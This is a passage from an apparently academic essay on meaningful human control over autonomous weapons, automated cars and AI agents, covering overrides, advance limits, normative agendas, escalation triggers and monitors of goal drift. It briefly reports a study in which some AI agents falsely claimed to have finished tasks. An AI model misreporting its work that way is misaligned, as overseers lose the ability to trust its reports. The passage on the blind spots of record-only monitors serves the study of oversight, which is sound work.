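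Baum and colleagues therefore want people to inspect whole sequences of actions, with records that show how the agent arrived at them. The records must also be short enough for people to read, since a million correct justifications would not help if no one had time to read them. Inspectors also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work. In a test of live agents by Shapira and others, which Baum and colleagues cite, some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

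Another approach is to study the people who use a system. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), Suryana and colleagues used the tracking and tracing conditions to study 103 Tesla users in 2025. Their method finds gaps between what drivers expect and what the car does, but it does not score how well a car meets the two conditions. It also has to be adapted to each case, and the evidence for it comes only from driving. A manufacturer could use the method to find where problems may lie, but not to certify that a car is under meaningful human control.

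George and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations relied on interviews or crash analyses. They instead looked for signs in the driving itself, using a simulator to measure how hard the driver and the automation pushed the steering wheel in opposite directions. The stronger this conflict was, the less the drivers felt that the car had understood their intentions (p = 0.001). A car could measure this conflict continuously, which might help show where its behaviour departs from the driver's proximal reasons.

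The drivers' ratings don't measure tracking, though, because the automation in the experiment followed a path recorded in advance and would not have changed it if the driver had wanted a different one. Drivers could feel more or less understood by the automation depending on how well the path happened to suit them, much as the viewer in the Wimbledon example happened to be right.

For high-risk uses, Baum and colleagues require that people be able to check an AI agent's actions against their own reasons and correct those actions. If nobody can yet build such an agent, they would postpone deployment rather than relax the requirement. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to deploy the agent, as Green's proposal does for government agencies that rely on human overseers. It would be inconsistent to demand evidence that people can use an override but accept without evidence that a system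 lacking one responds to human reasons.

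## Control set before the system acts

A system's behaviour is easier to check if the system can meet only a few kinds of situation. For example, a munition that can operate only where hospital ships never sail does not need to recognise them. Some writers conclude that people can have meaningful control over a system by setting limits on it before it starts, even if nobody can stop it afterwards.

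### How old a decision may be

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, insists that a human decide on each attack near the time it begins. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) quotes his 2012 requirement that whoever verifies the targets and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must answer for the result. He bases this standard on rights to human dignity. A practical advantage of deciding close to the attack is that the information is more recent.

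In *NATO's Targeting Process*, Roorda (2015) argues that careful planning can be enough for meaningful human control. He says no rule in the laws of war requires the weapon itself to distinguish soldiers from civilians or to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. In his view, the effect of a decision to attack must comply with the law, and humans make that decision when they choose when and how to use a weapon with given abilities.

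In NATO's procedure, political leaders first approve broad sets of targets. Military staff then work out which effects would serve the commander's goals, select and validate targets, and compare the available weapons. They reject a weapon if using it against a particular target could not meet legal standards, and this would include an autonomous weapon. Once the commander has assigned a weapon, the unit plans the mission in detail, taking into account the time of day, the usual movements of civilians and how the munition fragments. After the mission, staff assess the results.

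Advance planning works best for targets that planners already know well. Other targets appear unexpectedly, or planners know too little about them to schedule an attack. Under NATO doctrine, as Roorda describes it, someone must then gather more data and a designated authority must approve the attack. NATO's procedure therefore already includes something like Asaro's near-time decision. A weapon that finds its own targets would skip this step, unless approving a type of target in advance counts as approving each one.

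Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) similarly object that control at the planning stage is largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity and deeply problematic when a weapon operates among civilians. But they also think imposing one protocol on every autonomous weapon would be too restrictive.

The near-time decision and the planning both come before launch, so neither gives anyone a way to recall a missile. Bullets and artillery shells can't be recalled either, yet Horowitz and Scharre think that armies have had to ensure human control over weapons since the bow and arrow. Horowitz and Scharre require operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. They also require good design, testing and training, but they don't expressly require a means of recall. Asaro and Roorda mainly disagree about how much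 may happen between the human's decision and the weapon's effect.

### Limits on place, time and target

Wood defends the use of weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. He objects to the demand for direct control over individual attacks because it would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. It might also rule out a munition that splits into several warheads with separate targets. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He argues that meaningful control requires humans to be in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

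People can limit a weapon through its hardware. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Operators can also choose the place and time of the mission and program the weapon to switch off after an hour. They can specify what counts as a target, how strong the evidence must be before the weapon attacks, and which markings rule out an attack.

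Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibration. It can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its operators might keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but enemy tanks are still in the field.

They could also add a camera and require the sensors to agree. If radar and camera each misclassified one bulldozer in ten as a tank, and their errors were independent, requiring both to identify a tank would reduce the mistakes to one in a hundred. But the weapon would also miss more tanks. On soft ground, for instance, a tank may cause so little vibration that operators have good reason to switch the seismic sensor off.

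Some of these limits are more dependable than others. The five-mile range holds no matter how badly the software misreads the scene. A rule against attacking bulldozers works only if the weapon can recognise them, and a limit on where it operates works only if planners are right about who will be there.

### The thermostat

Wood also denies that a system must track its user's moral reasons to be under the user's control. He sets the thermostat in his office to 72°F (22°C), and it runs the heating and cooling without him. In his view, this gives him guidance control over the temperature, although the thermostat cannot respond to moral reasons. For example, if a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting, Wood has a moral reason to warm the room, but the thermostat has no information about this.

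To answer the possible objection that a thermostat is too simple to count as autonomous, Wood imagines one that uses machine learning to detect how warm he feels and adjusts the room to suit him. On the day of the meeting he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, which is bad for his colleague. Wood adds that he may be able to change the setting only early in the morning. Even so, he holds that the thermostat was under his meaningful control and that he simply failed in his duty to his colleague, perhaps because he forgot.

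The morning deadline makes this an example of control without the ability to intervene. But the example is convincing partly because Wood made his mistake while he could still change the setting. If he had first heard of the visit at noon, it would be harder to say that he controlled the temperature that afternoon.

A defender of tracking can also reply that the thermostat never had to respond to moral reasons by itself. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the system includes the people who use it, and Wood could have responded to his colleague's condition by changing the setting. On this reading, the system could track Wood's reasons only until the morning deadline.

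Wood's other example is someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. The shooter does not control where the bullets land but, according to Wood, clearly has meaningful control over the gun and uses it with gross negligence. Otherwise, he argues, a gust of wind could destroy control. This shows that people can control a process without controlling its results. On this view, meaningful control is a weak safeguard, because the shooter can have it and still endanger the people below. Elsewhere Wood also requires users to know a system well enough to reasonably foresee its effects and narrow the possible outcomes. The blind shooter does not seem to meet this standard.

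The stricter standard may bring tracking back. Wood himself writes that limits make a weapon "track ever closer" to its users' aims. Limits do this by removing situations in which the weapon would act against its users' wishes. The anti-tank weapon still can't tell a bulldozer from a tank, but in an empty field at night this probably makes no difference. If a bulldozer did cross the field, the weapon would attack it. So whether the weapon tracks its users' reasons depends on whether the test includes every possible situation or only those the users had good reason to expect.

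### Extending the will or handing it over

In Wood's account, meaningful control depends on whether a system extends the human will or offloads it. A "will-extending" system carries out the decision of a person who understands the system well enough to use it for that purpose. If a soldier decides to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and launches a weapon that can do so, each strike follows from the soldier's decision. A "will-offloading" system leads people to hand over the decision itself. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. An analyst who trusts the software more than her own judgment may approve every strike by hand without meaningfully controlling any of them.

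Studies of automation bias give some support to Wood's argument. If it is correct, a human who approves each attack can have less control than one who has launched a weapon that nobody can stop.

He considers the objection that an officer who sets the parameters of such software does the same thing as one who sets a weapon's parameters. He answers that whoever launches the weapon must think through the targets, bystanders and limits beforehand, knowing that nothing can be changed later. With the software, the recommendation comes first and influences all the deliberation that follows.

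This difference is real, but it does not neatly separate weapons from recommendation software. An officer can launch a weapon because software recommended it, or reuse last week's settings without thinking. An order to attack anything hostile in a province for a month also leaves most of the target selection to the weapon. Wood calls his account of the distinction a "brief first look" and accepts that some recommendation software does not take over its user's will.

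He assumes that states act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He argues only that a lack of control need not be what is wrong with autonomous weapons, not that armies should use them.

### A written agenda for an AI agent

Baum and colleagues develop a similar idea for AI agents. Their main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It deals with dozens of messages an hour, so she would lose most of the benefit if she had to approve each reply. If she only looked at overall patterns now and then, she might notice problems too late. They propose that she do most of her supervising before and after the agent acts, through what Sheridan calls planning, teaching and learning.

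Managers often supervise people in this way, by setting goals and judging results. But a new assistant picks up the unwritten rules of an office from colleagues and can explain in conversation how he understands a task. Baum and colleagues do not think that people can rely on this with an AI agent. The research leader therefore has to state her reasons in a form that the agent can follow and that she can later check. They call this statement a "normative agenda" and give it four kinds of content, illustrated here with her case:

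- Purposes are what the agent should pursue and which purpose comes first in a conflict. She might put supervising students before interviews with journalists.
- Authorisation boundaries are what the agent may and may not do. It might be allowed to schedule meetings but not to forward unpublished manuscripts.
- Considerations are values, commitments and institutional norms, such as confidentiality, that guide the agent where the rules do not settle a case.
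- Escalation triggers are conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to a human, such as high uncertainty, high stakes or a gradual drift in its decisions.

She cannot write a complete agenda at the start, because a rule that seemed sound may no longer hold when a new fact comes up. The agent may turn down unsolicited media requests, for example, but she would want an exception for a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Baum and colleagues therefore describe a repeating cycle in which she specifies the agenda, the agent operates under it, and she inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda. When she discovers that the agent has been turning students away, she may realise that she never wrote down her commitment to mentoring.

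Something must also make the agent follow the agenda. This could be the agent's training, restrictions built into its software, or outside barriers such as a monitor that halts the agent.

Baum and colleagues regard the agenda as a complement to intervention, and the escalation triggers set in advance when a human must step in. Devitt describes a similar arrangement in which an unmanned boat crosses the ocean by itself, but a person operates it remotely when it has to avoid a collision.

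A trigger is useful only if something detects that its condition holds and someone is available to respond in time. An agent that is confidently wrong will not set off a trigger for uncertainty. One reason to keep an ordinary override alongside the triggers is that a human can then interrupt without waiting for the agent to set one off, although the human still has to notice the problem.

### Answerability without fault

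Suppose the research leader wrote a good agenda and inspected the agent's work carefully, but the agent still exposed a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Matthias's argument suggests that nobody is responsible. Baum and colleagues disagree, drawing on what one of them, Maximilian Kiener, calls strict moral answerability. On their view, the research leader owes the people affected an account of her reasons whether or not she was at fault. She may be able to justify what happened, or concede that it was wrong but offer an excuse. She becomes open to blame only if she can do neither.

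The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Kiener replies that the agent's user had that opportunity. She could not have prevented this particular disclosure, but she could take precautions against disclosures in general, which is a way of responding to the same reasons. If the agent failed to follow a sound agenda because of a design flaw, its provider is answerable too, but that does not make her less answerable.

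If this is right, someone can always be answerable for harms within the scope of their role, even if they cannot intervene. But the argument closes this part of the responsibility gap by making responsibility depend less on control. The research leader must answer for a disclosure that she could neither foresee nor prevent, so her being answerable does not show that she was in control.

### Command instead of control

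Some writers prefer the term "human command" to "human control". Devitt compares human command to advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" for operations in which people cannot decide well at the time. These include operations that are too fast, such as automatic defence against a cyberattack, and operations that are too slow for anyone to stay attentive, such as long-range undersea surveillance. Commanders would watch simulations that slow down the fast operations and speed up the slow ones, so that they could judge the system's behaviour at a human pace.

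The comparison is limited because a commander decides about other people's lives, while a patient decides only about her own body. A doctor can also interpret the patient's directive in the light of what has happened since, whereas the machine has to apply the commander's directive by itself. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough to be controlled by directives given in advance.

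In a 2026 paper also called *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth and colleagues start from "mission command", in which a leader states the purpose and the desired result and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A practical reason they give for this approach is that an enemy can disrupt the communication link that constant supervision depends on. But mission command relies on qualities that machines may lack. The paper's table of mission command principles lists mutual trust as not applicable to machines, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as applicable only in some contexts.

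*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* instead proposes "meaningful human certification" and points out that humans often cannot respond to threats in time.

Replacing "control" with "command" does not settle the dispute, because people can also disagree about whether meaningful command requires the ability to intervene. A general who has lost contact with a unit may still be responsible for the orders it was given, but would normally want to be able to send new ones.

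### Twenty minutes and three days

How well limits set in advance work depends on how much can happen within them. Suppose one munition searches 25 km² of nearly empty sea for twenty minutes, while another searches 10,000 km² for three days, and that ships that must not be attacked appear at an average rate of one per hour in every 10,000 km². On average, one such ship would appear in the search area in every 1,200 of the short missions, while 72 would appear during each long mission.

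Suppose also that each munition mistakes 1% of these ships for warships, that its mistakes are independent, and that it can attack repeatedly. The chance of a wrongful attack on the short mission is about 1 in 120,000. On the long mission, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.72, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.72), or about 51%. The munitions could have identical software, since the difference in risk comes entirely from the limits on area and time. Real traffic is less regular than this, because fighting drives some ships away and attracts others.

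The commander of the short mission can also know more. Someone can survey 25 km² just before launch, and most of what they find will probably still be true twenty minutes later. The decision to launch is then close to what Asaro demands. On the long mission, the commander may know what type of ship the munition will attack but not when or where. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) addresses such weapons, where the people who decide on an attack do not set the specific time and place of the force.

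Wood sees autonomous weapons as a new generation of weapons that strike from a distance. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls them a fundamental departure from all earlier weapons, though not unlawful by nature. The short mission fits Wood's description quite well, since it resembles firing a missile at an area where only the enemy is present. The long mission seems closer to Cook's view.

The commander could divide the long mission into twenty-minute periods and have the munition shut down unless someone renews its authorisation. This would take 216 decisions and a working communication link, and with that link in place, an abort command may require little more. Refusing to renew the authorisation would also stop the munition, with a delay of up to twenty minutes, so a short time limit can provide some of what an override provides.

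Advance limits are most likely to be enough under these conditions:

- People know what the system will encounter, and this will not change much while it runs.
- Tests have shown how the system behaves in such surroundings, and it does not learn anything new in the meantime.
- The most important limits hold even if the software fails, as a short range does.
- The worst harm that the system could do within its limits is a risk that its users can justify.
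- Whoever sets the limits understands all this and has the authority to call off the launch.

The short mission can meet all of these conditions, although something may still happen after launch that would have changed the commander's mind. The long mission will usually fail the first condition. If the system recognized ships better, it would make fewer mistakes, but the commander would still know little about the circumstances of each attack.

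Someone who makes the constitutive claim can accept that the short mission is safe and still deny that anyone controls the munition in flight. On this view, good limits reduce the need for control but do not provide it. Wood would answer that the commander controlled the attack by setting its limits, as a gunner controls a shot by aiming.

### Limits that exist only on paper

Advance limits can also create an illusion of control. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that written agendas, inspection records and revisions can satisfy a regulator without changing what a system does. They cite work by Faas and others on how a human in the loop can make decisions look legitimate without really controlling them. Baum and colleagues think their requirements make such an illusion easier to recognise but cannot prevent it.

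Green's criticism of human oversight in government applies here. A planner who accepts the default limits for the hundredth mission may have thought about them no more than an official who approves every result an algorithm produces. An auditor could look for missions that planners narrowed or refused, and ask the planners what they knew about the area when they approved the others. If they approved every mission with the same settings, setting the limits may well be a formality.

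## Reasons that change while the system is running

A commander who sets good limits may still learn something after launching a munition that would have stopped her from launching it. Wood regards this as a risk with every weapon, because circumstances can change even while a bullet is in flight. That answer is harder to give for people who think control requires tracking, meaning that the system responds to human reasons. If the commander now has a decisive reason to stop and the munition carries on, it no longer seems to respond to her reasons, so tracking may require an override.

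### From tracking to an override

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not draw this conclusion, but one can reconstruct an argument for it largely from what they say:

1. A system tracks people's reasons only if it would behave differently if the relevant reasons were different.
2. Those reasons can change while the system is running, and the new ones may be decisive reasons to stop it.
3. The system can respond to such a change only if the change reaches it in some way.
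4. A channel through which a person's changed reasons stop or redirect a running system is an intervention capacity.
5. Therefore, a system that tracks people's reasons for as long as it runs requires an intervention capacity.

The definition of tracking does not specify when the reasons must differ. If the commander had wanted to spare the warships that morning, she would have given other instructions or not launched. In that sense, even an unstoppable munition can track the reasons she had at launch. The argument depends on a more demanding reading, in which the system's behaviour must respond to changes in her reasons after launch.

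Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to intend the demanding reading. They compare tracking to the way mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of a room, and a thermometer stuck at its morning reading would not be tracking the temperature at noon. They also write that if a commander's reasons came to justify a change of plan, the system would change its behaviour accordingly. They hold that users have a duty to check whether a system responds to "dynamic moral reasons". Someone could still insist that only the reasons at launch matter, but tracking would then be a much weaker condition, which a car could meet by accepting a destination and then not responding to its passenger for the rest of the trip.

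### Surrender and ceasefire

Suppose the munition finds a warship whose crew has stopped the engines and raised a white flag in full view of the munition's sensors. The commander always had a reason to spare people who surrender, and the white flag makes that reason apply. If the munition can recognise a surrender, it can turn away without a message from anyone, so tracking this kind of change does not require the ability to intervene.

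An abort button might not help if the commander cannot see the scene, because she will not know about the white flag and her ability to intervene will be only nominal. In that case, a munition with good recognition would respond to her reasons better than she could.

Building such recognition is difficult, though. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that the robots of their time could tell ordinary civilians from those apparently taking part in armed resistance. A surrender may be just as hard to identify, especially through smoke or at night. If the munition misses a white flag that the commander can see, she needs an override, as she does with the hospital ship.

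Suppose instead that the crew has not surrendered, but the two governments agree on an immediate ceasefire in the tenth minute. The warship has the same crew and guns and keeps the same course, so even perfect observation of the ship would reveal no reason to spare it. The reason is a decision made far away, and someone or something has to relay that decision to the munition.

Someone other than the commander could stop the munition. For example, a government could broadcast a coded signal that shuts down every munition in flight. The capacity to intervene would still exist even if the commander had no way to use it, because it only requires that somebody can stop the munition while it is operating. This fits Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which allows the relevant reasons to be those of people other than the operator.

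If the governments had announced before the launch that the ceasefire would start at noon, the commander could have set the munition to switch itself off by then. The commander therefore needs a communication link to the munition only if the ceasefire is announced after the launch.

### A user who changes her mind

A woman sends her automated car across town to collect a sofa. When the car is halfway there, she decides she no longer wants the sofa. Nothing on the road or in the shop shows that she has changed her mind, so the car can respond only if she tells it.

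Her change of mind is probably not a relevant reason in the theory's sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven speak of moral reasons, and they do not require a system to follow its operator in all circumstances. A bus stays on its route when a passenger decides she wants to go somewhere else, and few people would say it is out of control. A wasted trip to a furniture shop seems similarly harmless.

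Other changes of mind matter more. The commander may think again and, without any new information, come to believe that her attack, though lawful, is not worth the deaths it will cause. If tracking covers any changes of mind, it should cover this one, because her new reason is plainly a moral one and she had the authority to decide on the attack.

But a system can sometimes respond to a person's changed reasons without that person doing anything to redirect it. Wood's learning thermostat, for example, would presumably warm the room if he took off his sweater, even if he had forgotten about the thermostat. A car might detect that its passenger has fainted and drive her to a hospital. Calling this an ability to intervene would be a stretch, since a person who has fainted is not exercising any ability. So the premise is too broad when it counts every way a system can respond to changed reasons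 as an ability to intervene.

This exception covers only changes that a machine can detect. It may be unable to detect the commander's second thoughts until she expresses them, and if expressing them stops the munition, she has an override.

### The vehicle on Mars

In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's example, a vehicle on Mars responds to commands from its operator on Earth with a delay of about 14 minutes. If the vehicle counts as tracking the operator's intentions, tracking does not have to be immediate. The operator can intervene, but the delay may make this ability nominal.

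How much the delay matters depends on whether the change begins on Earth or near the vehicle. Suppose the vehicle moves at 4 cm per second. If scientists on Earth decide to examine a different rock, their order takes 14 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle travels about 34 m in that time. If they are responding to a crater in a picture from the vehicle, the picture also takes 14 minutes to reach them. The vehicle then travels about 67 m between taking the picture and receiving the order, so it would drive into a crater 50 m away before the order arrived.

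A crater sensor on the vehicle would remove this problem, but it would not detect that the scientists had become interested in another rock. Better sensors can therefore replace human messages about the vehicle's surroundings, but not messages about what people on Earth have decided.

The 14-minute delay in stopping the vehicle on Mars also suggests a defence of munitions that nobody can recall. If a commander changes her mind, a munition that switches itself off after ten minutes will stop sooner than the vehicle would. If the vehicle's delay is compatible with tracking, it may seem unfair to deny that the munition tracks the commander's reasons.

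But the vehicle stops because of the new order, while the munition would have switched itself off anyway. Nothing the commander thinks after the launch affects what the munition does. Her new reasons can only affect whether she launches another one. Each mission stops tracking her reasons at launch, so the last munition can still hit a ship she no longer has reason to attack, even if a campaign of many short missions could reasonably be said to track her reasons overall.

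### Shorter tasks, steadier reasons and partial tracking

Defenders of unstoppable systems can reply that a short, bounded task leaves little time for reasons to change. Suppose that, in a given war, a decisive reason to call off an attack arises at random about once every 30 days. The chance that one arises is about 0.05% during a twenty-minute mission and about 9.5% (1 − e^(−0.1)) during a three-day mission.

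A low probability that the reasons will change does not strictly satisfy the tracking condition, which concerns what the system would do if they were different, however unlikely that is. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition less strictly. They think a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could be under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane and never met any. If keeping cyclists away from the car helps achieve control, keeping a mission too short for new reasons to arise should presumably help too.

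The comparison is imperfect because a barrier can keep cyclists out of a lane, but nothing keeps a ceasefire from starting during a particular twenty minutes. The commander can reduce the risk by asking before the launch whether negotiations are under way.

Another reply is that distal reasons are more stable than proximal ones. A passenger may change her mind about the best lane several times during a journey and still want to arrive safely. People make plans partly to avoid reconsidering everything, and traffic laws rarely change during a journey. A system that mainly serves such reasons can run for a long time without new human input.

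However, a change in a distal reason can defeat many proximal ones at once. The ceasefire is a political decision, far from the choice of any particular target, yet it removes the case for attacking any of them. A munition that handles all the details by itself would keep carrying out the obsolete plan. Because distal reasons are stable, an override is less likely to be needed, but the rare cases that require one may be especially serious.

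Tracking comes in degrees and need only be good enough for the setting. A munition that responds to hospital ships and white flags but not to ceasefires might therefore meet that standard. If so, having no way to receive new reasons reduces control but doesn't necessarily end it.

This is plausible for many machines. A robot mower that finishes the lawn after its owner has changed her mind still responds well enough to her reasons. But it would be odd to show a weapon the same tolerance based on how many kinds of change it can handle, because a decisive reason to stop killing people should weigh far more than most other reasons.

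### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the song of the Sirens, which lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders not to release him however much he begs. When he hears the song, he signals them to untie him, but they tie him tighter.

The ship does not respond to what Ulysses now wants, but it does exactly what he decided it should do in this situation. Tracking a person's reasons therefore cannot always mean following the latest ones. People can decide in advance not to trust what they will want later, as a gambler does when he blocks his own betting account for a month. A commander might even have a good reason to give up the power to recall the system if she expected to be captured and forced to use it.

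Ulysses arguably still controls the ship, since it is following his plan and he foresaw that he would object. But he can do nothing to change its course, so one could also say that control passed to the crew when they tied him up. On either view, the sailors can still steer. Although they cannot hear, they can see, and they would avoid a rock that Ulysses had not known about. An unstoppable munition is more like a ship whose whole crew is tied up, because no one can intervene when something unforeseen happens.

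Ulysses also foresaw how he would change and had good reason to distrust that change. The commander never decided that the munition should ignore a ceasefire. If asked before the launch, she would have said that a ceasefire should end the attack, but the munition has no receiver, so she cannot recall it. Binding oneself in advance can justify the lack of an override only for the changes that a person meant to exclude.

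With this exception, the argument from changed reasons succeeds for one class of cases, those in which a relevant reason changes and the system cannot detect the change by itself. The system can then keep tracking reasons only if somebody can tell it to stop or do something else. In these cases the ability to intervene is part of tracking as well as a means to it, because a munition that would stop if the commander decided against the attack and told it so is a munition she can stop. The constitutive claim therefore gets some support from a theory that does not explicitly require an override.

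That support is limited, because many reasons change only when the system's surroundings do. An override can keep the system responsive to those reasons, but so can good sensors. A defender of off-the-loop systems can also reject the demanding reading and hold that a system on a brief task needs to track only the reasons people had at launch. Wood goes further and denies that control requires tracking moral reasons at all.

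### When reasons do not settle what to do

A system can track what a person's reasons favour only if those reasons favour something. Kozlovski argues that these reasons often fail to single out one option. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who believed that people usually have several options that are reasonable to choose and not unreasonable to reject. In Raz's example, someone chooses between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, and neither is better than the other.

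The two careers are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, but for many people it would not settle the matter. Tossing a coin between equally good options would also be rational, but it seems a poor way to choose a career. Kozlovski calls such cases "reasons underdetermination" and thinks they are common.

Reasons that change while the system is running are a problem for tracking if the system is supposed to weigh the relevant reasons and act on the result. Kozlovski imagines soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Their commanding officer can negotiate with them or punish them, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Designers could assign a number to each consideration and let a program calculate the best response. He finds this absurd because there may be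 no unit for measuring these considerations, and more information or computing power would not provide one.

Kozlovski considers three ways to make tracking workable and finds that none solves this problem:

- Designers could restrict the system to reasons that really count in favour of an action and ignore whatever else happens to motivate its user. But good reasons are often exactly the ones that leave the choice open.
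- They could give the system an explicit moral domain and keep it from acting outside that domain. The same kind of conflict can still arise inside it.
- They could use Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale of proximal and distal reasons. He objects that this would require a numerical value for every reason.

The last objection seems too strong, since the scale only has to rank reasons, which does not require numbers. But ranking reasons by proximity does not help the officer much. Justice and reconciliation are both distal, and neither clearly takes priority, so the scale does not settle the mutiny case.

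People can still choose in such situations. Kozlovski describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a person can create a new reason for one of the options by committing to it. If Chang is right, there may be nothing for a system to track until a human has decided. This would strengthen the argument from changed reasons, because a system cannot use sensors or predictions to learn of a reason that does not exist yet.

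The human could still make the decision before the system runs. Another approach Kozlovski describes is to choose one of several acceptable ways to make a vague standard more precise. Suppose a program recommends which of two patients should receive an organ, and the medical reasons do not settle it. The hospital could have decided months earlier that in such cases the patient who has waited longer comes first. The officer could have resolved, before any mutiny, never to execute soldiers who rebel over unpaid wages. Kozlovski does not say when the human must decide, though he suggests, as one remedy, that systems detect such cases and flag them for human intervention.

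People who decide early do so without knowing who will be involved, and they cannot settle conflicts they have not foreseen. When an unforeseen conflict comes up, the system could wait for a human's answer. That may work in a hospital, where a doctor can often reply within the hour, but not for a munition that cannot contact anyone. Waiting also works only if the system detects that its instructions do not settle the conflict. Some theorists think that AI systems should make no recommendation in these cases. Kozlovski points out that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common.

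It may often be acceptable for the system to just pick one of the options. If a scenic route and a quick one are both reasonable, a car can take either without going against its passenger's reasons. It can therefore track those reasons even when no single route is best.

The organ case is different because the patient who does not get the organ can fairly ask why. The other patient's age is not a sufficient answer if other factors favored the patient who lost. The doctor would have to explain how the system weighed these factors against each other, and somebody would have to answer for that choice. A rule that the hospital had deliberately adopted beforehand could provide a sufficient answer. The ability to override the system would not be enough by itself, since the doctor might have no better reason for choosing differently.

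## Override as protection against error

A munition can go wrong even if the commander's reasons never change and clearly favour one option. It may pass every test its makers thought of and still respond to the wrong feature of a scene, like the program that identified wolves by the snow around them. The usual practical argument for an override is that people cannot be sure beforehand that a system tracks their reasons, so someone should be able to stop it if it does not.

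This argument is instrumental because it values the override as a means of protecting against error. The value of that protection depends on how often the system errs, how much harm its errors do, and how often human intervention makes things worse.

### Why checks before launch may not be enough

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that tests before launch cannot settle everything. They ask whether a system still serves the goal that people authorised, and call a departure from that goal "goal drift". If they are right about the limits of testing, people may still need to override a system after launch.

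One of their results is that a monitor reading only the system's own record of its inputs, internal states and outputs must give the same verdict on any two runs that leave the same record. If only one of those runs has drifted, one verdict will be wrong. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. In thick fog, for example, a hospital ship and a warship might return the same radar echo. Nothing in the munition's record would then distinguish them, but someone who knew the hospital ship's position from another source could tell them apart.

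Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will keep a fixed goal forever. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program ever halts, which no algorithm can do. They conclude that checks have to take place during operation. However, the theorem covers all programs and an unlimited future, and it does not rule out knowing whether one munition will keep its goal for twenty minutes. That is what the commander needs to know, so the result gives her limited reason to want an override.

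They also calculate how far apart the checks may be. Suppose each step of an agent's work has at least a 95% chance of being correct if the earlier steps were. The chance that 13 steps are all correct is then at least 0.95^13, or about 51%. For 14 steps the guarantee drops to 49%, so anyone who wants to guarantee at least an even chance of no errors between checks must check every 13 steps. A task of 100 steps takes eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error 99% of the time, the chance that at least one check fails to correct an error is at most 3.8%.

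In the same model, a single check at the end would leave an error standing at most 1% of the time. Frequent checks are therefore mainly useful when an error does harm that a final check cannot undo, or when late errors are harder to correct. This is why Li and colleagues want a check before every irreversible action, such as sinking a ship, while a faulty report can wait for the final check. They would let machines carry out routine checks and require human judgment only for authorising and revising the goals and standards. Their argument supports checking the system while it runs, but the checks need not be made by a person who can stop it.

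### The human as fail-safe

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* gives humans three roles in the use of any weapon. As a "fail-safe actor", a human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or harming too many of them. As an "accountability attractor", a human can face criminal charges if the weapon does something unlawful. As a "moral agency enactor", a human ensures that machines do not make decisions about people's lives.

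The case for the fail-safe actor is that machines make different mistakes from people, even if they make fewer. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant, for the sake of argument, that weapons might one day outperform soldiers on average. But when researchers deliberately looked for inputs that would fool image-recognition systems, they found ways to make the systems mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon with a better average record could therefore still make a disastrous mistake that its operator would have noticed.

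The value of an override as protection against error depends on how often the machine and the person make the same mistakes. If a machine misidentifies one target in 100 and a person one in 20, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong about only one target in 2,000. If fog causes both to misidentify the same targets, the person adds much less protection.

The argument is directed at people who think a commander's judgment before launch is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who holds that a commander controls an outcome if some order of hers would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. This definition does not mention an override. They reply that a commander can rely on it only if she is confident that the battlefield resembles the one she has in mind, and in cluttered and changing surroundings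 she often cannot be. For instance, the enemy may move a radar next to a school while a munition is searching for radars. They dispute only that commanders can often meet Himmelreich's definition with such weapons, not the definition itself.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single rule for all weapons. The control they require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, with weapons that loiter, learn or move in swarms generally needing more. They adapt five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

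| Level | Division of work | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve | For targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can abort | For purely defensive systems that attack only objects, such as incoming rockets |
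| L5 | A program attacks without further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still a human's |

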